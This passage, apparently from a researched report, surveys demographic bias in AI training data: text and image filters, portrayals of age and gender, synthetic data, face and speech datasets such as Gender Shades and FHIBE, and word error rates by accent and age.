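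| Region mentioned | C4's blocklist | Llama Guard (Meta) | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Northern America | 64.7% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 61.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Southern Asia | 43.4% | 25.8% | 23.1% | 32.1% |

The researchers calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 99.3% means that the blocklist flagged almost every sentence mentioning Central America that any of the filters flagged. It isn't the share of text about Central America that a developer would lose, because it leaves out the sentences that passed every filter.

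The paper does not state how many sentences the Central American row is based on, only that each region had at least 50 and all regions together had 9,975. The list of slurs flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, so there were probably at least 400 of them, since even one match in a smaller sample would round to more than 0.2%. The result is therefore unlikely to be a chance finding from a tiny sample, although hundreds of sentences could still come from a few websites.

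The paper also doesn't identify the words responsible. The blocklist consists mainly of sexual vocabulary, so almost all the flagged sentences must contain a term from it, while one of the toxicity classifiers flagged just 8.1% of them. Pornographic sites that use nationalities as search categories would produce this pattern. If they are the cause, the filter is removing a demeaning portrayal of Central Americans, and the real problem is that the crawl contains little else about them. Reading a sample of the flagged sentences would show whether these sites are the cause.

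Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. For example, one toxicity classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, but one student wanted to keep it because people with the condition could use it. The students agreed 85% of the time (kappa = 0.46).

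This is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes, but 88.5% isn't the error rate for filtered text in general. The researchers chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably harder cases. Two students also can't represent the communities the sentences describe.

### Filters for images

Developers of image generators often keep only pictures that a scoring model rates as attractive. One widely used model is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the ratings it learned from came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They examined about 1.2 billion images that had scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of these reached 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality.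 Images with captions mentioning Muslims or Jews were less likely to reach that cutoff than chance would predict, while those mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely.

The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. No images of Islamic art or of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6.5, while 35 European paintings and 60 works of Asian art did. Part of the difference comes from the type of object. Nothing from the Greek and Roman department reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. The predictor gives higher scores to realistic paintings and photographs, so art from cultures that the museum represents mostly through carvings, textiles or ceramics tends to score poorly.

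*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) found evidence against the view that the LAION predictor prefers light skin. Xu tested four image scorers, including the LAION predictor, on photographs of 210 real faces, lightening and darkening each person's skin in small steps and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The LAION predictor scored the original photograph close to the highest, and changes in either direction lowered the score, whereas a preference for light skin should have raised scores as the skin got lighter. Changing the lightness of the background had a similar effect, which suggests that the predictor was penalising the alteration and not a particular skin tone.

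The LAION predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin in AI-generated faces, but this bias almost vanished in real photographs. Xu attributes the difference to other features that the image generator changes along with skin colour. Audits that rely only on generated faces can therefore misjudge both the size and the direction of a bias.

Image filters could still be biased despite Xu's result. Only two of the four scorers clearly showed the preference for unaltered images, and skin lightness was the only demographic attribute that the method could test properly. The method compares each photograph with altered copies of itself, so it can't show whether unedited photographs of one group score lower than those of another. Xu also describes a 2026 study by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched sets of images by race and gender. Two of the same scorers, ImageReward and HPS, ranked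 White people highest. A scorer whose scores don't depend on skin lightness can still favour one group because of hair, facial features, clothing or setting.

### The case for filtering, and less costly filters

Good filters greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on well-chosen English text could match others with as little as a tenth of the data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, judges that rule-based filters removed a little useful text but much more noise. Filtering can also protect the groups it affects. In C4, the blocklist removed many of the AAL texts that native speakers found inappropriate or stereotyped.

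Filtering does not have to damage a model's knowledge of other cultures. Sabolčec and colleagues translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English quality classifiers. They then trained a small classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Models trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the data did about as well as those trained with earlier multilingual filters, and showed no loss on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

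Those tests don't measure whose writing a model learned from. A model could correctly answer questions about Tamil weddings after training on encyclopedia articles about them and almost nothing written by Tamil brides. The new classifier also applies English-language standards of quality to text in every other language.

Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of each language's pages, which limits the damage because a language whose pages all score poorly still keeps its share. Developers could do the same for locales or dialects wherever they can label them reliably, although the AAL results show how difficult such labelling is.

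Blocklists are the easiest filters to improve on because they ignore context. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using them for web data. Developers can also label doubtful text and keep it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta did this with toxic text for Llama 3 and used the labels at a later stage. Labelling keeps more ordinary writing but also more abuse, which developers must then handle in training.

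Lighter filtering may reduce performance less than developers expect. For *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 24 million samples of images paired with text, the researchers rated every exchange for quality but got the best general performance by keeping a broad range of exchanges. They had already cleaned the data and removed duplicates, so this result doesn't support using a raw crawl. Other researchers have trained image models on unfiltered global data to see what is lost through filtering.

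Developers need to check what any filter discards, not just its overall accuracy. Two quality classifiers in the *Tahakom* project had high accuracy on one set of Arabic web pages but identified none of the good pages in it. A better check would be to run the filter on writing known to come from different communities, compare the rejection rates, and have members of those communities read some of the rejected text.

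Outsiders can rarely check whose text the filters for commercial models remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code needed to reproduce their filters. Almost everything known about whose text is removed therefore comes from open corpora such as C4 and FineWeb.

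## How groups are portrayed in the data, and how synthetic data repeats it

Text and images that pass every filter can still misrepresent people, even when every group appears in large numbers. To detect this, researchers have to record what people are shown doing, how old they are or who is shown making decisions, and compare the results with real life.

Few developers release their training data, so many studies examine what trained models produce instead. These outputs are weaker evidence of dataset bias, because a skewed story or picture may also result from preference data, other choices in training or the wording of the request.

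### Women's ages in online images

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) searched Google Images for 3,495 English words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and kept the top 100 results for each. Three paid coders judged the gender of each face and placed it in one of seven age bands, from 0–11 to 75 and over. The researchers also analysed Wikipedia images and several existing collections of faces. Women were younger than men on average in all these sources.

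| Images | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, 3,434 categories | Paid coders | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, 1,251 categories | Paid coders | 0.71 of an age band |
| Celebrities on IMDb, a film and television site | Public biographies | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia pages on the same celebrities | Public biographies | 3.3 years |
| UTKFace, a set for training face-analysis systems | Software | 5.1 years |

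Coders might mistake make-up or photo editing for youth, but that can't explain the age gap among celebrities whose real ages are public. The celebrity images could still accurately reflect an industry that casts younger women.

The comparison with the US census is better evidence of misrepresentation, because the census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The researchers matched 867 of their categories to census occupations but compared ages by industry, since the census doesn't break down age by gender for each occupation. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet in Google's images men were older in all three. The age gap in the images was larger for occupations with higher status or pay, but these correlations were around 0.1, so status and pay each account for only about 1% of the variation in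 the gap.

For text, the study placed each of the 3,495 categories on two scales, from female to male and from young to old, according to how GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, represents the words. "Intern" lies towards the young and female ends, and "chairman of the board" towards the old and male ends. The two scales had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models gave similar results. The web text these models learned from probably links women with youth too, but the researchers did not count such links in the text itself, and they leave the causes of the pattern to future work.

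The researchers also ran an experiment with 459 Americans to test whether the images affect beliefs. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, chose one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. Their estimates were 5.5 years lower when they chose a picture of a woman than when they chose one of a man. Compared with the estimates of a control group that searched for unrelated things such as apples, theirs were 1.75 years lower when they chose a woman and 0.64 years higher when they chose a man. Because participants picked the pictures themselves, their existing beliefs may explain some of the difference.

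### Older characters in generated stories

Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. Each request specified a story for "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person". They made each request to each model three times, producing 594 stories.

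When the request gave no age, the main characters' median age was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, compared with about a third of the world's adults. Fifteen of the 198 characters were 60 or over, all of them written by Gemini. Requests for an older adult produced a median age of 72, so people in late middle age were rare in both cases.

The stories rarely insulted older people, so the researchers distinguish two forms of ageism. Hostile ageism involves resentment or exclusion, such as portraying older people as a burden or as holding on to jobs that the young should have. Benevolent ageism is warm and protective but assumes that older people are less capable, such as by giving them help they didn't ask for or making decisions on their behalf.

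Younger characters helped the main character in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while characters of the same age did so in only 8%. In one Gemini story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." Some stories praised older characters in a way that presented their age as an obstacle, as in the sentence about Margaret. Fewer older characters solved the story's main problem themselves (46%, compared with 57% of younger ones), but the difference was not statistically significant, so older characters were not clearly more helpless.

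A toxicity classifier can catch an insult about old people, but it is unlikely to flag a description of a kind daughter taking over for an older parent. Safety training may miss this kind of bias too. Sojib and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zizhuo Chen and others in which language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism. The same tone appears in persuasive writing. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), three models wrote messages about energy and climate change for different age groups. The messages for people over 65 more often stressed warmth, care and tradition, while those for young people were more assertive.

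One weakness of the story study is that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated the characters' ages, and only 24% of the stories without a requested age stated one. The median age was also 30 in the stories that stated it, so the estimates probably didn't distort the main result. The wording of the request is a bigger problem, because a story "for an older adult" could mean one written for an older reader. A model might then have a patient grandchild explain online banking for the reader's benefit.

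The researchers also didn't examine any training data. They cite a 2015 study by Reuben Ng and colleagues, which found that American English text had portrayed older people more and more negatively over two centuries. This finding makes older writing a plausible source of ageism in models, but it doesn't explain why the stories are so warm.

### Tracing cultural answers to the corpus

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, compared a model's answers with its training text. They used OLMo-7B, a small language model whose developers released its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 110 cultures, the model generated 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, from prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The researchers then extracted the foods and garments and tested whether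 each one was associated in the corpus with the culture in the prompt.

A document counted as evidence for such a tie if it mentioned the term near the culture and focused mainly on that culture. The measure of focus was

log₂(mentions of this culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures),

which is zero or more when the culture has at least as many mentions as all the others combined. Documents that scored between −1 and 0 counted only if the term and the culture were within two sentences of each other. A culture's contribution score for a term is the number of such documents divided by the number of all documents containing the term. If "biryani" were in 10,000 documents and 2,000 of them tied it to India, India's score would be 0.2. The researchers classed a term as memorised for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for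 which the model had produced the term.

| Kind of answer | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for this culture | Kimono for a Japanese neighbour | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Memorised for another culture | Kimono for a Korean neighbour | 11% | 4% |
| Broader term derived from others | Robe | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Frequent term used for most cultures | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |

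Memorised terms made up 46% of the different foods and 26% of the different garments, but the model rarely used most of them. It repeatedly used a few terms that are very common in Dolma. Nearly all the garments it named for more than half the cultures appeared there at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. Mexico had the highest share of memorised food answers, at 42.2%, and Trinidad had none. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised terms.

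Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised terms, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The method may produce part of this correlation, because a culture that is mentioned more often will also tend to appear more often alongside any given term, which raises its contribution score for that term. The researchers also did not remove documents and retrain the model, so the results do not show that the corpus caused the memorisation.

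Li and colleagues treat memorised answers as desirable, but this is debatable for clothing. A Japanese neighbour is probably wearing jeans, so a model that always answered "kimono" would be stereotyping. Answers borrowed from other cultures are more clearly a fault. Models tended to take them from cultures with many documents and give them for cultures with few, so a model asked what a neighbour from a thinly documented country eats for dinner may name a dish from a better-documented country.

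Larger models also favour some countries, although nobody outside the companies that built them can trace the cause in the same way. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o questions that named no country, such as what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. Of the 29 countries they looked for in the answers, the United States was by far the best represented, and most of the others rarely appeared.

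### How generated data enters new datasets

Synthetic data is data generated by a model. Developers use it because it is cheap and can fill gaps in the data they have collected, but it can also carry patterns from a model's output into the next dataset. The web crawl accidentally brought the machine-written imitations of African American Language into C4, while other datasets, such as MONET, include synthetic data on purpose.

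How much generated images change a group's share of a dataset depends on the proportion of the dataset they make up. Suppose 14% of the people in a set of photographs are over 60, and a generator produces no images of people that age. If generated images make up 13% of the combined set, as they do in MONET, the share of people over 60 falls to about 12% (0.87 × 14%). If they make up half, it falls to 7%.

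Synthetic résumés can repeat a biased portrayal of women and men even when both appear in equal numbers. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and the advantage of age was larger for men. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. A developer who trained a hiring model on these résumés would be using gender-balanced data in which women have less experience than men for the same job.

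Human checks can miss such patterns if they are designed to catch other errors. To build a cultural dataset, Stepanyan and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to 300 items per country and topic, such as German clothing. Native annotators checked only the 30% of items least popular in web searches, and an item stayed if one of three annotators accepted it. This is a sensible way to find invented dishes and festivals, but familiar stereotypes are likely to be popular in searches and so go unchecked. The team also collected items from people in nine countries, which added about 200 new ones per topic.

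### Synthetic personas

A persona is a written profile of an invented person that developers give to a model so that it answers as that person might. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a set of personas that is 86% male and 61% White. The personas represent American police officers, most of whom are men. Their demographic details came from a statistical model built on US census data, so these figures are not evidence that language models prefer White men. The set would under-represent women only if someone used it to represent the general public.

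GPT-4.1 wrote each officer's appearance, behaviour and family history around the fixed details, drawing on summaries of police memoirs and archetypes such as the "Tough Cop". Human raters gave a sample of 55 personas an average of 4.85 out of 5 for ethical considerations, which included freedom from harmful stereotypes. But they rated each profile separately, and many stereotypes become visible only across a whole set. For example, a set would be biased if most of the women were anxious and most of the men were calm, even if no single profile seemed unusual. The published demographic counts can't show whether that happened.

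### Synthetic faces

For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese image models. They asked each model for 1,000 portraits of "a person" and 1,000 each of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful person. The FairFace classifier then estimated each face's gender, race and age.

When the request named no emotion, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces generated by six of the eight models. More than 80% of the faces from three models were White, while the researchers estimated that White people make up about 11% of the world's population. Part of that gap depends on the population used for comparison, since some Western models came closer to the populations of the United States and Europe. Older people were underrepresented whichever population the researchers used.

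Naming an emotion in the request changed who appeared in the portraits. Averaged over the eight models, people aged 40 to 59 made up 7.5% of the faces when the request named no emotion and 53.8% when it asked for an angry person. To check whether FairFace was mistaking scowls for wrinkles, the researchers tested it on generated faces of known age. It rarely confused broad age groups, whatever the emotion. A dataset that pooled all these images would contain plenty of middle-aged people, many of them angry. An emotion-recognition system trained on it might wrongly label middle-aged faces as angry.

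Black women and girls under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with about 5.3% of the world's population, and four models produced none. Wei and colleagues present this as a gap that checking one attribute at a time would miss. But in each of those four models, fewer than 1% of all faces were Black, so counting Black faces would have revealed the problem. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a better example of such a gap. Its faces were 97.4% under 40, 17.2% female and 13.9% Black. If these attributes were independent, young Black women would make up 2.3% of its faces (0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139), but they made up 0.6%. Wan2.1 also fell clearly short, with 6.4% against an expected 9.3%. The paper also counts shortfalls in FLUX and Qwen-Image, but these are small enough to be chance in samples of 1,000.

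### Whether the training data cause these portrayals

Training data are a likely cause of the patterns in generated faces. Wei and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of LAION-5B, one of MONET's sources. In one, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that emotion words in captions were linked to the gender and race of the people shown. In the other, Girrbach and colleagues predicted a substantial part of the bias in image generators from how often words and groups appeared together in the training data. Nobody has publicly audited the data behind the Chinese models in comparable depth.

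However, a model's output depends on more than its training data. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46.2% female faces when prompted in English and 0.3% when prompted in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt did not specify a gender. The training data were the same both times, so the difference must have come from how the model processed the prompt. Developers' choices also seem to affect the output. Hunyuan-DiT produced about 90% Asian faces, while most of the other Chinese models over-represented White people.

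A direct test of the data's effect would compare otherwise identical models trained on data that differ only in how they portray a group. The audits of stories, résumés and faces did not make this comparison. They also did not train new models on the material they generated, so they don't show how much of a portrayal a second model would learn from synthetic data, or whether adding real examples would correct it.

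## Age and ethnicity in face and voice datasets

Systems that recognise faces or transcribe speech are trained on photographs and recordings of real people. Researchers mostly obtain these by collecting pictures of celebrities, recruiting students, scraping images from the web or paying participants. Each method over-represents some ages and ethnicities.

### How researchers find faces

Photographs of celebrities are easy to collect online in large numbers, and their birth dates are public, but celebrities are a poor sample of the population. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a celebrity dataset that was long the standard test of face recognition, was 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

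University researchers can easily recruit students. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, found that undergraduates were recruited for a quarter of the face datasets with any information on age. One dataset consists of 100 students at Korea University, all aged 20 to 30.

Scraped images reflect who posts photographs online. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Europe and North America supplied about four-fifths of the images in each of two large collections, COCO and MIAP, while Africa supplied 3% or less. Collectors often use a face detector to find pictures of people, so faces it misses are left out of the dataset. Xiang and colleagues found that one common detector had trouble with bald men, so this step may exclude some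 older men.

Paying participants lets researchers set targets for age and ethnicity and ask people to describe themselves. This is the most expensive way to collect data, and it still reaches only people who have a suitable camera and time to take part.

### The 2021 audit of age in face datasets

Park and colleagues started from a list of 92 datasets mentioned in face recognition papers from 2014 to 2019. They read the documentation for all 92 and downloaded the 31 that were still available on acceptable terms.

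Only 24 of the 92 datasets had any information on age. Five explicitly included people over 65, and just one, the Iranian Face Database, included anyone as old as 85. Of its 616 people, about five (0.81%) were over 80. By comparison, 13% of the US population in 2010 was 65 or older, and 1.9% was at least 85.

Some of the other 87 datasets may also have included older people. Of the 24 datasets with information on age, eight had nobody over 65, and the documentation for 11 is unclear on this point. The 68 remaining datasets gave no ages. The audit is therefore strong evidence that researchers rarely recorded whether older people were present, but weaker evidence that they rarely photographed them. The available ages do skew young, however, with the reported averages coming to about 25.

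The researchers who did give ages obtained them in different ways.

| How researchers obtained ages | Share of the 24 datasets | Average number of people per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people when photographing them | 58% | 315 |
| Worked them out from other records, mainly birth dates | 21% | 169,368 |
| Guessed them from appearance | 13% | 5,384 |

The most reliable method produced the smallest datasets. A few very large celebrity collections account for most of the second average. Students or online workers made the guesses, and no documentation explained how the researchers had trained them. Such guesses can create label bias. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which online workers applied the labels "young" and "old" differently to men and women.

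### How open-ended brackets hide older people

Many datasets sort people into age brackets, and the oldest bracket often has no upper limit. In one face dataset it was "31 and above". If 20% of the people in a dataset are in a bracket labelled "50+", and nine in ten of those are in their fifties, people aged 60 and over make up only 2% of the dataset, but the documentation won't show this. An error rate for the whole bracket will mostly reflect errors on people in their fifties.

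Inconsistent age brackets make datasets hard to compare. The 10k US Adult Faces Database used 20–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60, while CAS-PEAL, a Chinese dataset, used 18–44, 45–59 and 60–74. Another dataset labelled celebrities only as "young" or "old". Park and colleagues recommend recording exact ages where possible and otherwise using national census brackets, which would at least allow comparison with the population.

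### Gender Shades

Gender Shades made skin tone a standard part of testing face analysis. It tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female. Because existing benchmarks had so few darker-skinned people, Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European countries (Finland, Iceland and Sweden). All six parliaments had many women.

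A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race partly because skin tone can vary widely within a racial category. They then tested products from three companies in the spring of 2017.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
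|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The often-quoted error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% come from different companies' products, and the gap within IBM's product was slightly larger than the gap between those two figures. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

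The African photographs were on average of lower quality than the European ones, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistent and high-resolution. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody in the other groups. So photo quality can't explain the whole gap, although the set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

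Skin tone itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. Their test also covered no Asian or Latin American country, and skin tone is an incomplete measure of ethnicity. When Xiang and colleagues later tested other systems, they found much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone.

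### What followed Gender Shades

According to Park and colleagues, the companies retrained their products on more balanced data, which cut the error rate nearly tenfold on a test similar to the original.

In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that most face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, varied in accuracy between demographic groups. Park and colleagues report that NIST's results also showed more false matches among older adults. NIST now publishes error rates by age, sex and race in a summary called *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025.

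A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. Better datasets would not have prevented all of them. For example, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

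Gender classifiers may also fail older women, though Gender Shades did not compare ages. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on two popular face datasets. With UTKFace, it correctly classified 89% of women in their twenties but 68% of those in their sixties. With FairFace, the figures were 84% and 58%. The model classified men in their sixties more accurately than younger men with both datasets. These results need some caution because the paper reports that neither dataset covers people over 70, although both have labels for that age.

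### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

Most of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed were scraped, and only four had documentation that mentioned consent. In 2025 their team at Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Developers may use it to test systems for bias but not to train ordinary models.

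Three companies recruited participants online and paid them at least the local minimum wage, with a median of 12 times that amount. Participants submitted photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality, skin tone and other details such as hair type. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money.

The table compares the geographic origins of the images with those in Casual Conversations v2, an earlier consent-based dataset from Meta, and with rough shares of the world's population.

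| Region | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0.0% | 19% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 49.8% | 59% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 0.0% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 42.5% | 8% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 5% |

FHIBE has far more images from Africa than most datasets, which makes it useful for finding errors that other tests miss. But only 0.3% of its images came from low-income countries, so it still provides little evidence of how AI systems perform on people there.

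Participants in Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) were aged 18 to 75. The dataset gives exact ages, so users can choose their own brackets. Sony had asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that younger people and those of African and Asian ancestry were over-represented, and older people under-represented.

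The recruitment companies found older people harder to recruit and offered them more money, which also gave people a reason to submit photographs of older strangers. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

The eligibility rules narrowed the sample further. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four American states could not take part. Sony also excluded adults whose illness, disability or cognitive impairment might prevent them from protecting themselves. This safeguard is sensible, but it leaves out many people with dementia.

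Even with these gaps, FHIBE revealed differences by age. Across seven tasks, such as finding faces or estimating body position, the groups with the best results more often included people aged 18 to 29, and those with the worst more often included people over 50. For face parsing, which labels each part of a face, much of the age gap came from poor results on grey or white facial hair. A developer could therefore start by adding pictures of grey-bearded men rather than older faces in general.

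The main obstacle to building training data this way is cost. Sony spent nearly $308,500 on collecting images, or about $10.75 per image submitted, and around $450,000 on checks, legal work and a data platform. At $10.75 per image, a training set the size of MONET, which has 103.8 million images, would cost about $1.1 billion.

### Who speaks in voice datasets

Speech datasets pair recordings with transcripts. The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says ten words and the system gets one wrong, misses one and adds one, the rate is 30%. It can exceed 100% when a system adds many words.

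Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on three English datasets.

| Test data | Recordings | What it records about speakers | Oldest group compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 2,620 | No demographic details | None |
| Common Voice 24 (online volunteers) | About 16,400 | Accent, gender, age | Fifties |
| Fair-Speech (US speakers reading set prompts) | About 26,470 | Ethnicity, age, gender, first language, social status | 46–65 |

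Indian-accented speakers supplied 511 of the Common Voice recordings, or about 3%. These tests provide no error rates for people over 65. Common Voice lets volunteers say that they are in their sixties or older, but the study compared only groups with at least 50 recordings, and older people probably supplied too few.

Measured error rates depend heavily on the test dataset. All nine speech recognition systems had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings, but between 4.7% and 32.2% on Fair-Speech. A developer who tested only on audiobooks would not see these higher error rates.

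The next table shows results for two of the systems, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

| Speakers | Test data | Whisper | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Fair-Speech | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| White | Fair-Speech | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Asian | Fair-Speech | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Indian accent | Common Voice | 19.0% | 7.8% |
| African accent | Common Voice | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| US accent | Common Voice | 7.5% | 5.8% |
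| Aged 18–22 | Fair-Speech | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Aged 46–65 | Fair-Speech | 11.4% | 2.8% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine systems. Everyone read the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain this. Reading from prompts also kept speakers from using the grammar of African American Language, so error rates could be higher in ordinary conversation. Qwen3 made fewer errors than Whisper for both Black and White speakers, but the reduction was larger for White speakers, so the gap between the two groups was 5.7 percentage points with Qwen3, compared with 0.8 with Whisper.

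A newer or larger speech recognition model isn't always better for everyone. Whisper's error rate on Indian accents was 17.6% for the small version, 13.2% for the medium and 19.0% for the large. Half of the large version's errors were added words, including phrases repeated over and over. It rarely did this with American or Canadian speakers.

Whisper performed worst for people aged 46 to 65, the age group for which Qwen3 performed best. Age may not explain these results, because the study did not adjust for differences in ethnicity or first language between the age groups.

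Age brackets can also make it hard to measure age bias in speech research. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) uses "51+" as its oldest group, which puts speakers aged 55 and 85 together. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) used recordings from several places, and the same age group covered ages 20 to 29 in Washington and 30 to 50 in others. The youngest group generally had the most errors, but the paper warns against attributing this to age.

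### Children's faces and voices

Speech recognisers do much worse with children than with adults, whose pronunciation is more stable. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 66% on recordings of Arabic-speaking children. An earlier large version of Whisper had a rate of 82% on the same recordings, but 56% and 18% on two general Arabic test sets. Differences in dialect and recording quality may explain part of that gap.

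Speech recognition accuracy also varies among children. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe signs of autism, but similar rates for children under and over eight with the same severity. A dataset that includes every age could still leave out the children whose speech is recognised least accurately.

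Children's data is scarce for good reasons. A young child can't give informed consent to having their face or voice published, and a parent who consents for them can't recall copies others have already made. Strangers could use the material to identify a child or make fake images. Scraping carries an even worse risk, since researchers have found child sexual abuse material in web datasets. In the United States, online services need a parent's consent before they collect photographs or voice recordings from children under 13. Sony accepted only adults for FHIBE.

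As a result, developers can't use FHIBE to check whether a system works for children. A reading tutor that mishears a child may mark correct reading as wrong. The shortage also affects software that estimates age from a face to keep children away from adult products, which needs testing on children's faces. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms.

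Researchers can collect children's data directly, with parents' permission and limits on access. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) cites a Dutch corpus from 2008, JASMIN-CGN, whose makers deliberately recorded children, older people and non-native speakers. Testing does not require releasing the data. Companies send face analysis algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs the companies never receive. The same arrangement could work for children's voices, but it would not give developers recordings to train on.

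## Age and ethnicity in health datasets

Developers of medical AI rely heavily on data that hospitals and clinics record while treating patients. Unequal access to care can bias these records, as can instruments that are less accurate for some patients. Bias can also come from the choice of outcome that a model is trained to predict.

### Who receives care and gets recorded

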